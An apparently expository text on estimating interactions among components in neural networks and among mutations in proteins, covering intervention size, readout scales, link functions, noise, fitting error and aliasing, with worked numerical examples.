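A high correlation is not evidence that the components work independently, because the prompts may have been too alike to reveal an interaction. The repetition head ranks second by patching score when all the names change, but falls outside the top 26 when the names are swapped.

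Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on networks compiled with Tracr because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in the 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually just add. A method that scores components one at a time can therefore do well on those 99 programs and still misrank heads in GPT-2. Success on a Tracr benchmark is weak evidence that a method handles interaction, unless the benchmark includes the other 30 programs.

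### The size of the change

Standard ablations do not fix the size of the change, as Ahmad and colleagues show by placing them all on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that has the same wording apart from the fact asserted. If a neuron's value is a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, m is the midpoint and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), then setting the neuron to v gives a "dose" of

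λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The unmodified value has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's value −1. The dose from "zero ablation", which sets a neuron to zero, therefore varies from prompt to prompt. If a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, outside the pair's natural range of −1 to +1. If the values are 3 and 2.5, the dose is −11.

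Ahmad and colleagues then measured how the contributions of neurons and other small units in later layers change with the dose, λ. Between −1 and +1, each unit's contribution is close to a straight line, own + γλ, where "own" and γ are constants for that unit. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units that the dosed neurons could affect. Moving from the unmodified value to the midpoint changes a unit's contribution by −γ, and moving to the partner's value changes it by −2γ. Two studies of the same neurons could therefore report interactions that differ by a factor of two. Beyond −1 the response levels off, so the straight line cannot be used to correct for an overdose.

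Making smaller changes to a network also shifts more of the variance to lower-order effects. *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers in which each block adds a correction to a running total. It proves that if every correction is multiplied by a small factor, a k-way interaction shrinks at least as fast as the kth power of that factor. Halving the factor would roughly halve single effects, quarter pair effects and cut triple effects to an eighth. Relative to the variance from single effects, the variance from pairs would then fall by a factor of 4 and that from triples by a factor of 16. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each SAE contribution, single effects explained more of the variance in eight of nine settings. In the image classifiers, scaling down the corrections moved interactions to lower orders but also changed the predictions, so the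 simpler pattern describes a network that behaves differently from the original.

Very small changes have their own cost. Erramilli considers an experimenter who moves an activation by a multiple ε of some chosen directions, divides the change in the readout by ε, and uses the result to estimate single effects. The error is at most

(L/2) ε κ² + τ/ε + ν,

where L is the largest curvature of the readout and κ² is the mean squared distance that the mask moves the activation when ε is 1. The error in the raw change is τ, and ν is whatever sampling error remains after the division. Large interventions run into curvature, through the term that grows with ε. Small ones magnify noise, because the experimenter divides τ by a small number. The two terms balance at

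ε = √(2τ/(Lκ²)),

so four times as much noise calls for an intervention twice as large. A mask that switches off many units usually moves the activation further than a single ablation does, which raises κ and with it the error from curvature. Although a network's computation is almost perfectly repeatable, τ is not zero in practice, since computers round numbers and experimenters average over a limited set of prompts.

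The curvature counted as error in the bound is what someone looking for interactions needs to measure. After the division, the pair effect is roughly ε times the second derivative, so it disappears as ε goes to zero. Gradients measure the effect of an infinitesimal change, so they cannot detect two features that matter only in combination.

Poor predictions for large interventions do not necessarily indicate interaction either. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, Erramilli found that gradients explained 94% of the variance for interventions of size 5 and 82% for size 8. Multiplying all the gradient estimates by one fitted number raised both figures to 96%, so most of the error was a general flattening of the response. Erramilli recommends testing at the scale where the results will be used. Testing a claim about deleting features therefore requires deleting them fully,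 even if smaller changes give tidier results.

### The prompts

Averaging over prompts can cancel interactions of opposite sign. Suppose the readout is s₁ + s₂ + 2s₁s₂ on one prompt and s₁ + s₂ − 2s₁s₂ on another. The interaction term accounts for 67% of the variance on each prompt, but the average readout is s₁ + s₂, which has no interaction. Averaging can also exaggerate interactions. If the readout is 3s₁ + s₁s₂ on one prompt and −3s₁ + s₁s₂ on another, the interaction term accounts for 10% of the variance on each prompt but 100% of the variance in the average readout.

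Measured effects vary enough between prompts for this cancellation to matter. For 22 of the 26 heads in GPT-2's name-choosing circuit, the standard deviation of the restoring effect across prompts is larger than its average. Yan and colleagues find that the strongest interactions in image classifiers differ from one image to the next, although many images share a core set. Erramilli warns that an average over diverse prompts may blend several mechanisms and describe none of them. Ma and colleagues avoid the cancellation by computing a residual for each prompt and then taking the median, though a median can still hide a minority of prompts with strong interactions.

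The choice of examples also matters. Ahmad and colleagues kept only the pairs of statements that a model judged correctly in both versions, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. This makes the doses easier to interpret, but the results cover only cases where the model is right, and the neurons may combine differently when it is wrong.

### The readout

The readout can itself introduce interactions. Suppose a model prefers the correct answer by 1.5 logits and each of two features contributes 1 logit. Measured in logits, the effects add. But if the readout is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, removing either feature changes nothing and removing both changes the answer, so the whole effect is an interaction. Probabilities are also nonlinear in the logits, but less abruptly, and the next section covers them. Ma and colleagues checked their method using a linear function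 of the altered activation as the readout. The variance left over after single effects was zero to within rounding error, as expected.

Most studies of language models measure the difference between two logits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the logit of the correct token minus that of a distractor, because this is often more informative than the raw probability of one token. The difference also excludes the effect of any feature that raises or lowers both logits equally. Researchers must also decide which spellings of the answer to include. Ahmad and colleagues average the logits of up to five forms of "true", with different capitals and spacing, and subtract the average for "false".

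### What a report needs to state

To interpret a claim such as "single effects leave 2.2% of the variance unexplained", a reader needs to know how the experimenter made each choice. That figure comes from Ma and colleagues' study of subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, and the table gives a checklist of the choices, filled in for that study.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Units and how they were selected | The 16 most active SAE features on each prompt, at layer 24 |
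| What stays fixed | The rest of the activation, including what the SAE fails to reproduce |
| Starting run | The unmodified prompt, with every feature on |
| Replacement value | Zero for each removed contribution |
| Size of the change | The whole contribution |
| Distribution of masks | Each feature on with probability one half, independently |
| Prompts | 100 prompts that end just before the verb |
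| Order of averaging | One residual per prompt, then the median |
| Readout | Logit difference in favour of the correct verb |
| Test data | 128 masks per prompt, kept out of the fit |

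## Choosing the scale on which effects should add

Features can each make a fixed contribution to a network's answer and still appear to interact, because the readout bends the total. Suppose three features each add 4 to the log-odds of the right answer to a yes/no question. (For a probability p, the log-odds is log(p/(1 − p)). With only two possible answers, it equals the difference between their logits.) With no feature on, the log-odds is −6, so it rises to −2, 2 and 6 as the features come on. Nothing interacts on this scale. But the probability of the right answer is

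p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)),

an S-shaped curve known as a sigmoid, and it goes from 0.002 to 0.119, 0.881 and 0.998. The first feature to come on adds 0.117, the second 0.762 and the third 0.117.

The Walsh coefficients of these probabilities are 0.220 for each feature, 0 for each pair and −0.161 for the triple. Third-order interaction makes up 15% of the variance, so an investigator who saw only the probabilities might start looking for a mechanism that needs all three features. Other readouts of the same network would suggest other mechanisms:

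| Readout | None on | One | Two | Three | Singles | Pairs | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.998 | 84.8% | 0% | 15.2% |
| Loss (−log probability) | 6.002 | 2.127 | 0.127 | 0.002 | 82.0% | 18.0% | 0% |
| Accuracy (right or wrong) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |

Judge scores (grades from a person or another model) can behave like accuracy. If a judge grades from 1 to 5 in proportion to the probability and rounds to whole numbers, the four cases get 1, 1, 5 and 5, and the variance splits as in the last row.

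The result also depends on the starting log-odds. The pair effects on probability are zero only because the four log-odds are symmetric around zero. If the log-odds start at −10 and each feature still adds 4, single effects account for 59.8% of the variance in probability, pairs for 34.6% and the triple for 5.6%.

### Fitting the curve along with the effects

Geneticists call this global epistasis, or nonspecific epistasis: apparent interaction that comes from applying one curve to a sum of separate effects. In symbols,

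readout = g(a + Σ bᵢxᵢ),

where the sum in brackets is the score and the curve g is the link function. An investigator can also put pair terms in the score, to represent interactions that the curve does not account for.

Ignoring a nonlinear scale can produce many false interactions. In *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed the total through a mildly saturating curve. A standard Walsh analysis of the result found interactions up to fourth order.

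To make the correction, they first work out each mutation's average effect and add these averages up to predict the value for every genotype. Then they plot the measured values against the predictions, fit a smooth curve through the points, and use it to straighten the data before running the Walsh analysis. In a simulation with both a curve and real interactions, the corrected coefficients matched the true ones with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.24 without the correction.

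Five of the seven published datasets they examined were curved. In one, on antibiotic resistance, correcting for the curve almost eliminated two large pair interactions that the original researchers had considered important for evolution, and changed the sign of about a fifth of the interaction coefficients. That dataset was curved because the original researchers had converted their resistance measurements into fitness values using an exponential distribution. Interactions above second order still remained in all seven datasets after the correction.

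Park and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this approach. The first step estimates the effects as if there were no curve, so a strong curve distorts the predictions that the second step uses. Straightening the data also magnifies noise near the ends of the curve. In the three-feature example, an error of 0.002 in the highest probability would put the log-odds anywhere from 5.4 to 7.7, while the same error at a probability of 0.5 would shift them by 0.008.

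Park and colleagues therefore estimate the curve and the effects together, choosing whatever values best predict the measurements. Their link function is

y = L + (U − L)/(1 + e^(−s)),

where s is the score, and L and U are the lowest and highest values that the readout can take. It adds only two parameters to the model. They fitted 20 protein datasets with and without it and tested the predictions on variants that they had left out of the fit:

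| Effects in the model | Median R² without the sigmoid | Median R² with the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Singles | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Singles and pairs | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Adding a two-parameter sigmoid to the single-effects model improved its median fit more than adding all the pair terms did. The sigmoid helped most in datasets where most variants were at the top or bottom of the measurable range, and it made little difference in a dataset where nearly every variant fell within the range. Park and colleagues conclude that these limits are the main cause of global epistasis in their data.

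A more flexible curve can account for more of the variation. Sailer and Harms note that with a sufficiently complicated polynomial, the curve would account for all of it, leaving none to interactions. The order of fitting also matters. Otwinowski and Nemenman (2013), in *Genotype to Phenotype Mapping and the Fitness Landscape*, studied a stretch of bacterial DNA that controls a gene. They chose the curve that made single effects fit best and kept it when they added pairs. They acknowledge that this probably understates epistasis. A newer software tool, *MoCHI*, avoids this by fitting a flexible curve (a sum of sigmoids) at the same time as the single and pair effects.

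### An antibody at the detection floor

The most extreme case among the 20 datasets is an antibody called CR9114, which binds an unusually wide range of influenza viruses. Phillips, Lawrence and colleagues made all 65,536 combinations of 16 of the mutations that separate it from its unmutated ancestor, and measured how strongly each one bound proteins from three viruses (*Binding affinity landscapes constrain the evolution of broadly neutralizing anti-influenza antibodies*, 2021). For influenza B, their assay could not measure binding weaker than a set limit, and they recorded any weaker binding as equal to that limit.

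For influenza B, Park and colleagues count 99.9% of the variants as being at this floor. Single effects explain 1% of the variance without the sigmoid and 97% with it.

A simplified version of the antibody shows how this can happen. Phillips and colleagues found measurable binding in 0.3% of the variants and identified eight mutations as required, each present in over 90% of the variants that bound. If a variant bound exactly when it had all eight mutations, one variant in 256, or 0.4%, would bind. Single effects would explain 8/255 of the variance, or 3%, and pairs 28/255, or 11%, leaving a residual beyond pairs of 86%. Yet a sigmoid applied to a sum of single effects fits this rule almost perfectly. If the score starts at −150 and each required mutation adds 20, a variant with seven of them scores −10, which is close to the sigmoid's minimum, and a variant with all eight scores +10, which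 is close to its maximum. The residual beyond pairs is therefore either 86% or practically zero, depending on the scale.

In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai object to using the sigmoid here because the measurements were already on a logarithmic scale proportional to binding energy, and energies should add without further transformation. They argue that the sigmoid assigns a strong separate effect to each mutation, implies binding too weak to be physically meaningful, and hides these implausible values below the floor. They think that several mutations that do little alone create binding together. They regard this as a real high-order interaction, which is important because proteins may gain new functions this way.

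We cannot settle the question from readings at the floor, because a variant recorded there may bind slightly too weakly to measure or not at all. Newer measurements give some support to both sides. Dailey, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Epistasis and pleiotropy constrain the evolution of cross-reactive breadth*, found that the mature antibody binds influenza B only about nine times more strongly than the weakest binding the earlier assay could measure. A typical single mutation weakened this binding by a factor of 6.6, so two such mutations would take it below the earlier assay's limit even if their effects simply added. This comparison is rough because the newer study tested different mutations and a different strain of influenza B. The study also found a plausible physical basis for interaction. At one position, the mature antibody has an amino acid whose hydrogen bond holds two of the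 binding loops in place, and the ancestor has no such bond. Two substitutions at that position abolished the mature antibody's binding to influenza B but hardly affected the ancestor's binding to another influenza protein.

Researchers can handle a floor without fitting a sigmoid. Dupic and colleagues recommend measuring the assay's own curve directly where possible, and otherwise using censored regression, which treats a reading at the floor as "this value or lower" and leaves the scale above it unchanged. Phillips and colleagues instead set the required mutations aside and analysed the others. For influenza B, the effects of single mutations were then enough, although so few variants bound that the data could hardly have revealed interactions.

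### Interactions that imitate a curve

Park and colleagues tested whether their sigmoid might absorb real interactions. They simulated a protein with only third-order effects, passed the result through a sigmoid, and found that models limited to single and pairwise effects explained none of the variance, as they should. In another simulation, they used realistic interactions and no sigmoid. The fitted values of L and U were so far apart that the fitted sigmoid was nearly straight over the range of the data, and the model recovered the correct share of variance for each order.

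Dupic and colleagues found a case where pair effects produce misleading curvature. They simulated 12 positions with small single effects, four pair effects of −1 among just four of the positions, and no curve relating the summed effects to the readout. When they plotted the readouts against the predictions of a single-effects model, the points still bent as if the measurement were saturating. Because the pair effects are all negative and share positions, they create a systematic bend instead of random scatter. This may be why Park and colleagues' simulations did not reveal the problem.

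With as few as three switches, a model with pairwise interactions and a model that applies a curve to the number of switches on can fit the same data. Suppose each switch that is on lowers the readout by 0.1, and each pair that is on lowers it by a further 1. The readout is then 0, −0.1, −1.2 or −3.3 with zero, one, two or three switches on. Because it depends only on how many are on, a decreasing function of that number fits equally well, and the two models can't be distinguished even with perfect measurements of all eight masks.

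A fourth switch could distinguish the pair model from a global curve. If the pair model is right and the fourth switch takes no part in the interactions, it changes the readout by the same amount whichever of the other three are on. Under a global curve, its effect would depend on how many of the others are on. Suppose it contributes half as much as each of the others before the curve is applied, and the curve is straight between the known points. It then lowers the readout by 0.05 when the others are off, by 0.55 when one is on and by 1.05 when two are on. An investigator can therefore fit the curve using some of the switches and check whether it predicts how the effects of the rest change.

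Dupic and colleagues recommend four checks before transforming any data:

1. Is there reason to expect the effects to add on the scale as measured?
2. Do the readouts fall within the range that the assay can measure?
3. Does a specific interaction account for the curvature?
4. Does the transformation give a more concise model?

### Logits, probabilities and loss in networks

Network researchers have an advantage with the first two checks because they know the final nonlinear function exactly. A language model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the results. The division alone can make unrelated features interact. Suppose a model is choosing between three words whose logits are all 0. One feature adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and another adds 3 to the logit of "London". The probability of "Paris" is 0.333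 with neither feature on, 0.909 with only the first, 0.045 with only the second and 0.488 with both. The interaction is −0.13 on the probability scale, +1.37 on the log-probability scale and zero on the difference between the "Paris" and "London" logits.

Mixing scales within one calculation causes further trouble. Some geneticists predict the combined effect of mutations by multiplying their separate effects, but then measure the departure from that prediction by subtraction. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, prove that this always gives a pair interaction the right sign, but can give a triple the wrong one. For example, suppose deleting any one of three genes cuts growth to 0.5 of normal, and deleting any two, or all three, cuts it to 0.4. The mixed formula gives

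0.4 − (0.5³ + 3 × 0.15 × 0.5) = +0.05,

where 0.15 is each pair's departure from the expected 0.25. The consistent formula is a ratio, 0.4 × 0.5³/0.4³ = 0.78, and a ratio below 1 means a negative interaction. When Chitra and colleagues applied the consistent formula to 7,957 published interactions among three yeast genes, 12% changed sign. The same mistake is possible with a network's probabilities, for instance if a researcher predicts a joint ablation by multiplying the proportional drops from single ablations and then subtracts.

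Loss needs particular care because it barely changes with log-odds when a model is confidently right, but changes steeply when the model is wrong. This curve alone could in principle produce the huge interaction in DNABERT-2, where two ablations did far more damage together than separately. If a single prediction started with log-odds of about 10.8, and the ablations lowered them by about 7 and 5.7 separately and by the sum of the two together, the three increases in loss would almost exactly match those that Tzanakakis and colleagues measured. Their figures are averages over many predictions, so this is only a possibility, but repeating the measurement on log-odds would test it.

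No curve that only rises or only falls can explain the cancellation in SmolLM2, where a second ablation undid almost all the damage from the first. If each ablation lowered a score by a fixed amount, and loss always rose as the score fell, ablating both would do more damage than ablating either one alone. Such a curve can change the size of a switch's effect but not its direction, so it can't explain the film review either, where the effect of "never" changes direction when "fails" is blanked.

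Using logits removes the softmax but leaves any nonlinearities inside the network. Transformers rescale an activation to a standard size before most layers read it, so removing one feature makes the others slightly larger. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 4 units to an activation, the rest contributes 12, and all three point in directions at right angles. The activation's length is then 13. Dividing by this length gives 3/13, or 0.231, to a later component that reads only the first feature. Removing the second feature raises this to 0.243, even though the component never reads that feature. The interaction is small here but would grow if the second feature made up more of the activation. To test whether rescaling causes an interaction, the experimenter can hold the divisor at its value in the unmodified run, repeat the ablations, and see whether the interaction disappears. A sigmoid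 is the wrong correction because the rescaling does not act on a sum of the features' effects.

### When a fitted curve explains the result

An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the total through a curve. A neuron that responds only when three features are on together therefore applies a link function to a sum and also imposes a joint requirement, so both sides of the antibody dispute would be right about it. A fitted curve is an explanation if the investigator can find the part of the network that computes it (such as one neuron, the softmax or a saturating layer) and show that changing the score there changes the readout as the curve predicts.

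For some mechanisms, no single increasing curve can make the effects add. Suppose a readout is 1 when switches 1 and 2 are both on, or when 3 and 4 are both on, and otherwise 0. If the readout were an increasing function of a score that sums the switches' single effects, switches 1 and 2 would need a higher score than 1 and 3, so switch 2 would need a larger effect than switch 3. But switches 3 and 4 would also need a higher score than 2 and 4, so switch 3 would need a larger effect than switch 2. Both cannot be true, so a model with single effects and one increasing curve will mispredict some masks, and the errors are evidence of separate mechanisms.

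A curve can also fit well and still mislead people about behaviour. In the simplified antibody, single effects explain 97% of the variance once the sigmoid is included, yet removing any one of the eight mutations abolishes binding, and adding any one of them to the ancestor does nothing. Someone who took the 97% to mean that each mutation contributes its own share of binding would get both results wrong. A network feature that matters only in combination with others, such as part of a rare trigger for unwanted behaviour, would be just as easy to overlook.

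Logit differences are usually the better scale for studying how a network computes its answer, while probabilities or accuracy are usually better for predicting what it will do. Shares of variance measured on different scales are not directly comparable. In the three-feature example, raising the highest log-odds from 6 to 60 would make that one value account for most of the variance in log-odds, but would change the probability by less than 0.003. An investigator can compare a model fitted to logits with one fitted to probabilities by converting both sets of predictions to the same readout and measuring their errors on the same held-out masks.

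## Estimating each order from limited and noisy data

A pairwise model may predict held-out masks badly because it leaves out real higher-order interactions, because the readouts are noisy, or because the investigator measured too few masks to estimate the coefficients accurately. Noise and too few measurements usually make a function look more complicated than it is.

### Noise looks like higher-order interaction

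Suppose an investigator measures all 65,536 masks of 16 switches, and each readout has an independent random error with variance σ². Every Walsh coefficient is an average of all the readouts with some signs reversed, so each has the same noise variance, σ²/65,536. The constant, the single effects and the pairs account for only 137 coefficients. The other 65,399 are third order or higher, so they contain 99.8% of the total noise variance.

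*Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes* (Neidhart, Szendro and Krug, 2013) gives the same result for a function whose true values are independent random numbers. Order k receives a share of the variance equal to n!/(k!(n − k)!) divided by 2ⁿ, which for 16 switches puts 79% of the variance in orders 6 to 10. The shares alone therefore can't distinguish a noisy experiment from a system in which every mask has its own unpredictable value. Measuring the same masks again can separate the two cases, because only real effects reappear.

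Repeated measurements also let the investigator correct for noise. If the investigator measures each mask r times and the repeats have variance v, the averaged readouts contain noise with variance v/r. All of that noise variance should be subtracted from the total variance, and 99.8% of it from the variance above second order. For example, suppose the averaged readouts have a variance of 1.05, with 0.06 of it above second order, and v/r is 0.05. The residual beyond pairs appears to be 5.7% before the correction and is 0.0101/1.00, or 1.0%, after it.

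An investigator who knows only the size of the errors can simulate a noise floor, the amount of interaction that noise alone would produce. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* does this for a large set of gene knockouts. It keeps the measured growth rate of each single knockout, sets the growth rate of each double knockout to the product of the two single rates, and adds random errors that match the reported uncertainties. The analysis still finds epistasis in these mock data, although they contain none.

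Testing coefficients one at a time requires a strict threshold because there are so many of them. In *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms resampled the measurement errors to estimate each coefficient's uncertainty, then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 65,399 higher-order coefficients, a coefficient would have to be about five standard errors from zero to pass. In every dataset they studied, at least one coefficient of fourth order or higher passed.

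The number of possible tests grows even faster when the search includes interactions that appear only on particular genetic backgrounds. In *Higher-order interactions in fitness landscapes are sparse*, Eble, Joswig and colleagues (2020) count the smallest sets of genotypes that can reveal a departure from additivity. There is one such set for two mutations, 20 for three, 1,348 for four and 353,616 for five. Testing all 353,616 at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 17,700 false positives from noise alone.

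### Subtracting readouts or fitting them

The most direct way to estimate an interaction is to measure only the masks in its definition. An effect of order k needs 2ᵏ readouts, each with its own error, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2 with each order. Park and colleagues found in simulations that effects estimated this way had much larger errors than a single measurement.

Least squares uses every available mask to estimate every coefficient. When all the masks of 16 switches are measured, this is equivalent to averaging each difference over all settings of the other switches. The table gives the standard errors as multiples of σ, the error in one readout.

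| Order | Subtraction from one starting state | Averaged over all backgrounds | Walsh coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.031 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 256 | 256 | 0.004 |

The error in an averaged effect doubles with each order, but it starts much lower than the other method's error. The two errors are equal at order 16, where there are no other switches to average over. A Walsh coefficient of order k is the averaged effect divided by 2ᵏ, so its error is the same at every order.

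Subtraction is least accurate when predicting masks far from the starting state. A pairwise model built this way uses 137 readouts: the starting state, the 16 single changes and the 120 double changes. Its prediction for the mask with all 16 switches changed is 105 times the starting readout, minus 14 times the sum of the single-change readouts, plus the sum of the double-change readouts. Errors of size σ in the readouts produce an error of about 120σ in the prediction. If the pairwise model is correct, a least-squares fit to 256 random masks would typically be off by about 1.1σ.

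A noiseless network would avoid the magnified errors, but extrapolation would still be necessary. The mask that changes everything contains 560 triples, and readouts with at most two changes give no information about any of them. Park and colleagues tried this approach on their 20 protein datasets, using the wild type and its single, double and triple mutants to predict variants with more mutations. The median R² was below 0.2 whether the model stopped at singles, pairs or triples.

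### Fitting error in a network without noise

A network's readout has almost no measurement noise unless it involves something random, such as sampled text or a judge's grade. But coefficients fitted to a sample of masks still have errors, because any interactions left out of the fit act like noise. They scatter the readouts around the fitted model's predictions, and least squares adjusts the coefficients to follow some of that scatter.

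The error on held-out masks therefore has two parts:

held-out error = residual beyond pairs + fitting error.

A standard approximation gives the size of the fitting error if the masks are random and the omitted interactions behave like independent noise. For a model with p coefficients fitted to M masks, the held-out error is the true residual multiplied by

1 + p/(M − p − 1).

Ma and colleagues repeated their pairwise fits with different numbers of masks, and their results follow this formula closely. The residuals in the table are combined figures for the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The last column shows how often the pairwise model ranked held-out masks more accurately than the single-effects model.

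| Masks in the fit | Held-out residual | Factor from the formula | Residual divided by factor | Settings where pairs ranked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.07% | 7.2 | 0.42% | 9 of 18 |
| 192 | 1.52% | 3.5 | 0.43% | 17 of 18 |
| 224 | 1.10% | 2.6 | 0.43% | 18 of 18 |
| 256 | 0.92% | 2.2 | 0.42% | 18 of 18 |

The corrected residual barely changes, which suggests that the true figure is a little over 0.4% and that more than half of the 0.92% is fitting error. Ma and colleagues report the uncorrected figures and caution against treating them as precise, because the residual still changed by about 21% between 224 and 256 masks. The ranking was much more stable, as its rank correlation with the measured readouts changed by only 0.14% over the same step.

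The formula may also explain why pairs did so poorly with 160 masks. The single-effects model has only 17 coefficients, so its factor is 1.1, compared with 7.2 for the pairwise model. Adding pairs therefore reduces the squared error only if they account for at least about 85% of what the single effects leave unexplained, compared with about half when there are 256 masks.

Fitting error makes pairwise interactions appear to explain less than they do. Suppose single effects truly leave 3% of the variance unexplained and adding pairs reduces this to 0.5%, so pairs explain 83% of what single effects miss. With a fit to 256 masks, the unexplained variance on held-out data would be about 3.2% for single effects and 1.1% with pairs added, and pairs would seem to explain only 66% of what single effects miss.

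In extreme cases, adding pairs makes the predictions worse. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 feature directions to a model's activations and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. They fitted effects on 512 combinations and tested the predictions on another 512. For law questions, the held-out residual rose from 0.77 with single effects to 0.93 with pairs. It also rose in four of the other 13 subjects. Adding terms to the fit can't raise the true residual. For law, dividing by the factors for 512 combinations would give 0.74 with single effects and 0.68 with pairs.

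Repeating an experiment with new masks reveals random variation but not this bias, because sets of the same size all have about the same inflation. Detecting the bias requires varying the number of masks as well. Ma and colleagues measured the random variation by drawing five new sets of 384 masks for each of 50 prompts in nine settings. For a given prompt, the pairwise residual typically varied by 18% of its average, while the rank correlation varied by 0.16%.

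Neidhart and colleagues describe a relation that an investigator can use to bound the residual without fitting any coefficients. Changing one of n switches at random reverses the sign of a kth-order product with probability k/n. If a function contains only terms of order k, readouts for inputs that differ in one switch therefore have a correlation of 1 − 2k/n. For a mixture of orders, the correlation ρ gives the average order, weighted by variance, as n(1 − ρ)/2. With 16 switches and a correlation of 0.86, the average order is 1.12. Since every term is at least first order, terms of third order or higher can account for at most 6% of the variance. The estimate of ρ has sampling error, and any noise lowers it. *Inference of fitness landscapes with heterogeneous patterns of epistasis across sites* develops a more detailed version, with a separate correlation for each set of positions at which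 two sequences differ, and tests it on a simulated dataset containing 15% of the possible sequences.

### Missing masks and identical columns

Least squares can handle missing masks if they are missing at random. Park and colleagues show that the averaged effects then remain unbiased, because the omitted higher-order terms have no systematic relation to the terms in the model. But *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* points out that, with masks missing, the intercept in the ±1 coding no longer equals the average readout, and the coefficients change when the investigator adds a higher order.

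Non-random gaps in the sampled masks can move variance from one order to another. Suppose the readout is s₁s₂s₃, a pure three-way interaction. If switch 3 is on in 90% of the sampled masks and switches 1 and 2 are each on in half, a pairwise fit gives s₁s₂ a coefficient of about 0.8. That fit is correct for the sampled distribution, but switches 1 and 2 have no pairwise effect when all masks are weighted equally.

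Some masks are also much more informative than others. In the influenza B data from the last section, ten single effects and the sigmoid explain 90% of the variance, but Park and colleagues needed more than 16,000 random variants to find those effects because nearly all the variants were at the detection floor. For another antibody with the same number of variants but almost none at the limits, 99 random variants were enough. A network readout that is usually saturated would cause the same difficulty, however repeatable it is.

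Even a well-estimated pairwise model can predict extreme readouts poorly. Otwinowski and Plotkin (2014), in *Inferring fitness landscapes by regression produces biased estimates of epistasis*, find that pairwise regression tends to underestimate high fitnesses and overestimate low ones. This distorts estimates of how many peaks there are and how many paths have steadily rising fitness. The simplified antibody from the last section, which binds only if it has all eight required mutations, is an extreme case. If binding is scored as 1 and not binding as 0, the best pairwise model without a sigmoid predicts 0.14 for the variant that binds.

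Aliasing occurs when two terms take the same values on every mask in the sample, so their regression columns are identical. Erramilli gives the example of two components that the experimenter always switches together. In the 0/1 coding, xᵢ, xⱼ and xᵢxⱼ are then the same column, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether an effect belongs to one component, the other or the pair.

Two different pairs can also be aliases. Suppose an experimenter uses only masks in which an even number of four switches are on. The product of all four s values is then always +1, so s₁s₂ equals s₃s₄ on every mask. An interaction between switches 1 and 2 therefore fits the data exactly as well as one between switches 3 and 4. Measuring the same masks again would not tell them apart, but measuring one mask with three switches on would.

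Fixing the number of switches that are on causes a less obvious problem. If exactly 8 of 16 switches are on in every mask, the 120 pair products always add up to −8. The investigator could then add the same amount to every pair coefficient and keep every prediction the same by adjusting the constant.

Random masks rarely produce exact aliases, but columns can still be similar. The condition number is one measure of this similarity. Here it is the ratio of the variance of the worst-determined combination of coefficients to that of the best-determined one. In the fits by Ma and colleagues, it was typically 580 with 160 masks and 41 with 256.

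Held-out masks reveal an alias only if they break the pattern that caused it. If the experimenter randomly splits even-numbered masks, both halves contain the same alias and the wrong pair passes the test. In a simulation with known effects, Erramilli gave an irrelevant component the same pattern as a causal one on the training masks, then exposed the false effect by testing on independent masks. Erramilli notes that a harder test, with a false pair aliased to a true pair, has not yet been done.

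Whether the investigator holds out masks or only repeat measurements also matters. Only 81 variants in the influenza B data were above the floor, so Park and colleagues held out repeat measurements instead of variants. The 97% that single effects and a sigmoid explain is therefore evidence that the model is not fitting noise, but weaker evidence about variants that weren't used to fit it. In a deterministic network, repeat measurements are identical, so holding them out would test nothing.

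### What a sparsity penalty does to the shares

When there are many coefficients and few masks, researchers often add a sparsity penalty such as the lasso. This reduces fitting error but biases the share of each order by an amount that depends on how the variance is spread among the terms. Suppose one function has a single pair coefficient of 0.22 and another has 120 pair coefficients of 0.02, so that pairs contribute a variance of about 0.048 in both. With random masks and enough data, a lasso penalty of 0.05 moves each coefficient in the ±1 encoding towards zero by up to 0.05. The large coefficient shrinks to 0.17, which keeps 60% of the pair variance, while the 120 small ones all become zero.

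An investigator could then wrongly conclude that the second function has no pair interactions. Refitting the remaining terms without a penalty would undo the shrinkage in the first function, but it couldn't recover the lost terms in the second. Park and colleagues chose the penalty strength that performed best on held-out data, and checked that their conclusions didn't depend on using a penalty. Penalties work best when a few interactions account for most of the variance, which the next section discusses.

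### Deciding whether to add an order

Erramilli proposes moving to a larger model only if the held-out error is above the noise floor and the larger model reduces it reproducibly. Combined with the checks that Ma and colleagues used, this gives a procedure for deciding whether to go beyond single effects or pairs:

1. Choose the readout, the distribution of masks and the smallest improvement that would matter.
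2. Fit the current model on one set of masks and test it on others, including some that break any pattern in the first set.
3. Compare the held-out error with the noise floor, and stop if there is no clear difference.
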